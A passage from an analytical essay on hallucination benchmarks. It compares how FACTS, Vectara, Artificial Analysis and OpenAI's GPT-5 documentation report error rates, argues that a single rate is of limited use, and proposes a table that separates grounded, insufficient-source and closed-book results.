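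The FACTS Score weights its four tests equally, whatever mix of requests a user has. Claude 4.5 Opus and o3 have nearly the same score, but Claude is better at answering from documents and o3 is better at answering from memory. For a user who needs only these two kinds of answers, Claude gives more acceptable answers once documents accompany about 51% of requests. If documents accompany 90%, the expected scores are 59% for Claude and 38% for o3. These figures assume that the user's requests are as hard as the test's. The user's closed-book questions are almost certainly easier, because Cheng and colleagues selected the test's closed-book questions for difficulty.

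### The case for one number

Most people who choose a model will not do this arithmetic, and a single rate at least gives them something to compare. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the score from Vectara's detector as clear and trackable, and says it helps developers disclose how reliable their models are. A company that uses a model for one fixed task can learn a lot from a single rate, as long as it measures the rate on that task and keeps the documents and the judge the same. That rate is not a reliable guide to how the model will do on a different task.

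Public rankings also put pressure on developers. Artificial Analysis argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage laboratories to build models that attempt every question, which extends Kalai and colleagues' account of scoring to the market. A prominent hallucination rate gives developers a reason to reduce hallucination, and Vectara credits its leaderboard with driving progress. But it encourages them to improve only what the rate measures. A developer could improve on Vectara's leaderboard by making summaries shorter and vaguer, and on Artificial Analysis' by making the model decline more often. Neither change would necessarily help with the other failure, and the first would make the summaries less useful.

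The two failures vary together to some extent, so a rate for one carries information about the other. This is the most serious argument for using a single rate, but its strength depends on which models the buyer is comparing. In HALOGEN, which tested models ranging from Alpaca to GPT-4, the rank correlation between summaries and biographies was about 0.79. Among the 15 stronger models in FACTS, the highest correlation was 0.45, which would mean that one rate accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.45² ≈ 0.20). A single rate can help a buyer avoid a very weak model, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones, which is what most buyers are trying to do.

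Separate rates can also be combined into an overall ranking. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 Chinese and American models on "factual" and "faithful" hallucination separately and named GPT-5 the overall leader. A reader who disagrees with the weighting can look at the score for each category, which is impossible when a developer publishes only the total.

### A minimal report

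A short table would be enough for readers to work out most of what they need:

| Situation | What to report | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Source contains the answer | Unsupported claims | All claims in the responses |
| | Responses with at least one unsupported claim | All responses, leaving out refusals |
| | Refusals | All requests of this kind |
| Source lacks the answer | Wrong answers | All requests of this kind |
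| | True answers that the source does not support | All requests of this kind |
| | Abstentions | All requests of this kind |
| No source | Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, separately | All questions |

The first two rows prevent a model from looking good or bad just because its responses are short or long. True but unsupported answers need their own row because users disagree about whether they are failures. Anyone can use the three closed-book shares to calculate a rate with the denominator they prefer. The report should also describe the documents and questions, and state how often the judge agreed with people.

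Current rankings each supply part of this. Vectara publishes the share of summaries with unsupported content and the share of articles the model summarized. Artificial Analysis publishes enough data to calculate the shares of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly. FACTS comes closest to supplying everything. It reports all three closed-book shares and includes a document test, but that test doesn't separate unfaithful answers from unhelpful ones.

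OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 separates two conditions that many reports combine, with one chart for models without web access, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and another for models with it, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On FActScore, which checks facts in biographies, seven models had rates between 3.7% and 37.7% without browsing. Five of them also appear in the chart with browsing, with rates between 1.0% and 5.7%. The ranges are not directly comparable because the second chart omits GPT-4o and one version of GPT-5.

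The first chart shows results from a closed-book test but not how often each model abstained, so a low hallucination rate could mean that a model answered more questions correctly or that it abstained more often. The second chart, like the search test in FACTS, doesn't separate the possible causes of a false claim. Neither chart shows how a model performs on a document that the user supplied.

The largest gap in all of these publications is the insufficient source, and it could matter more than the headline rates. Imagine a help desk where 70% of questions come with a page that answers them, 20% with a page that doesn't and 10% with no page. If the model gives bad answers 5%, 30% and 20% of the time in those three situations, its overall rate is

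0.70 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.5% + 6% + 2% = 11.5%

Questions whose pages lack the information make up only a fifth of the total but account for more than half of the bad answers. A summarization leaderboard and a closed-book test could both measure this model accurately without showing where most of its errors come from.
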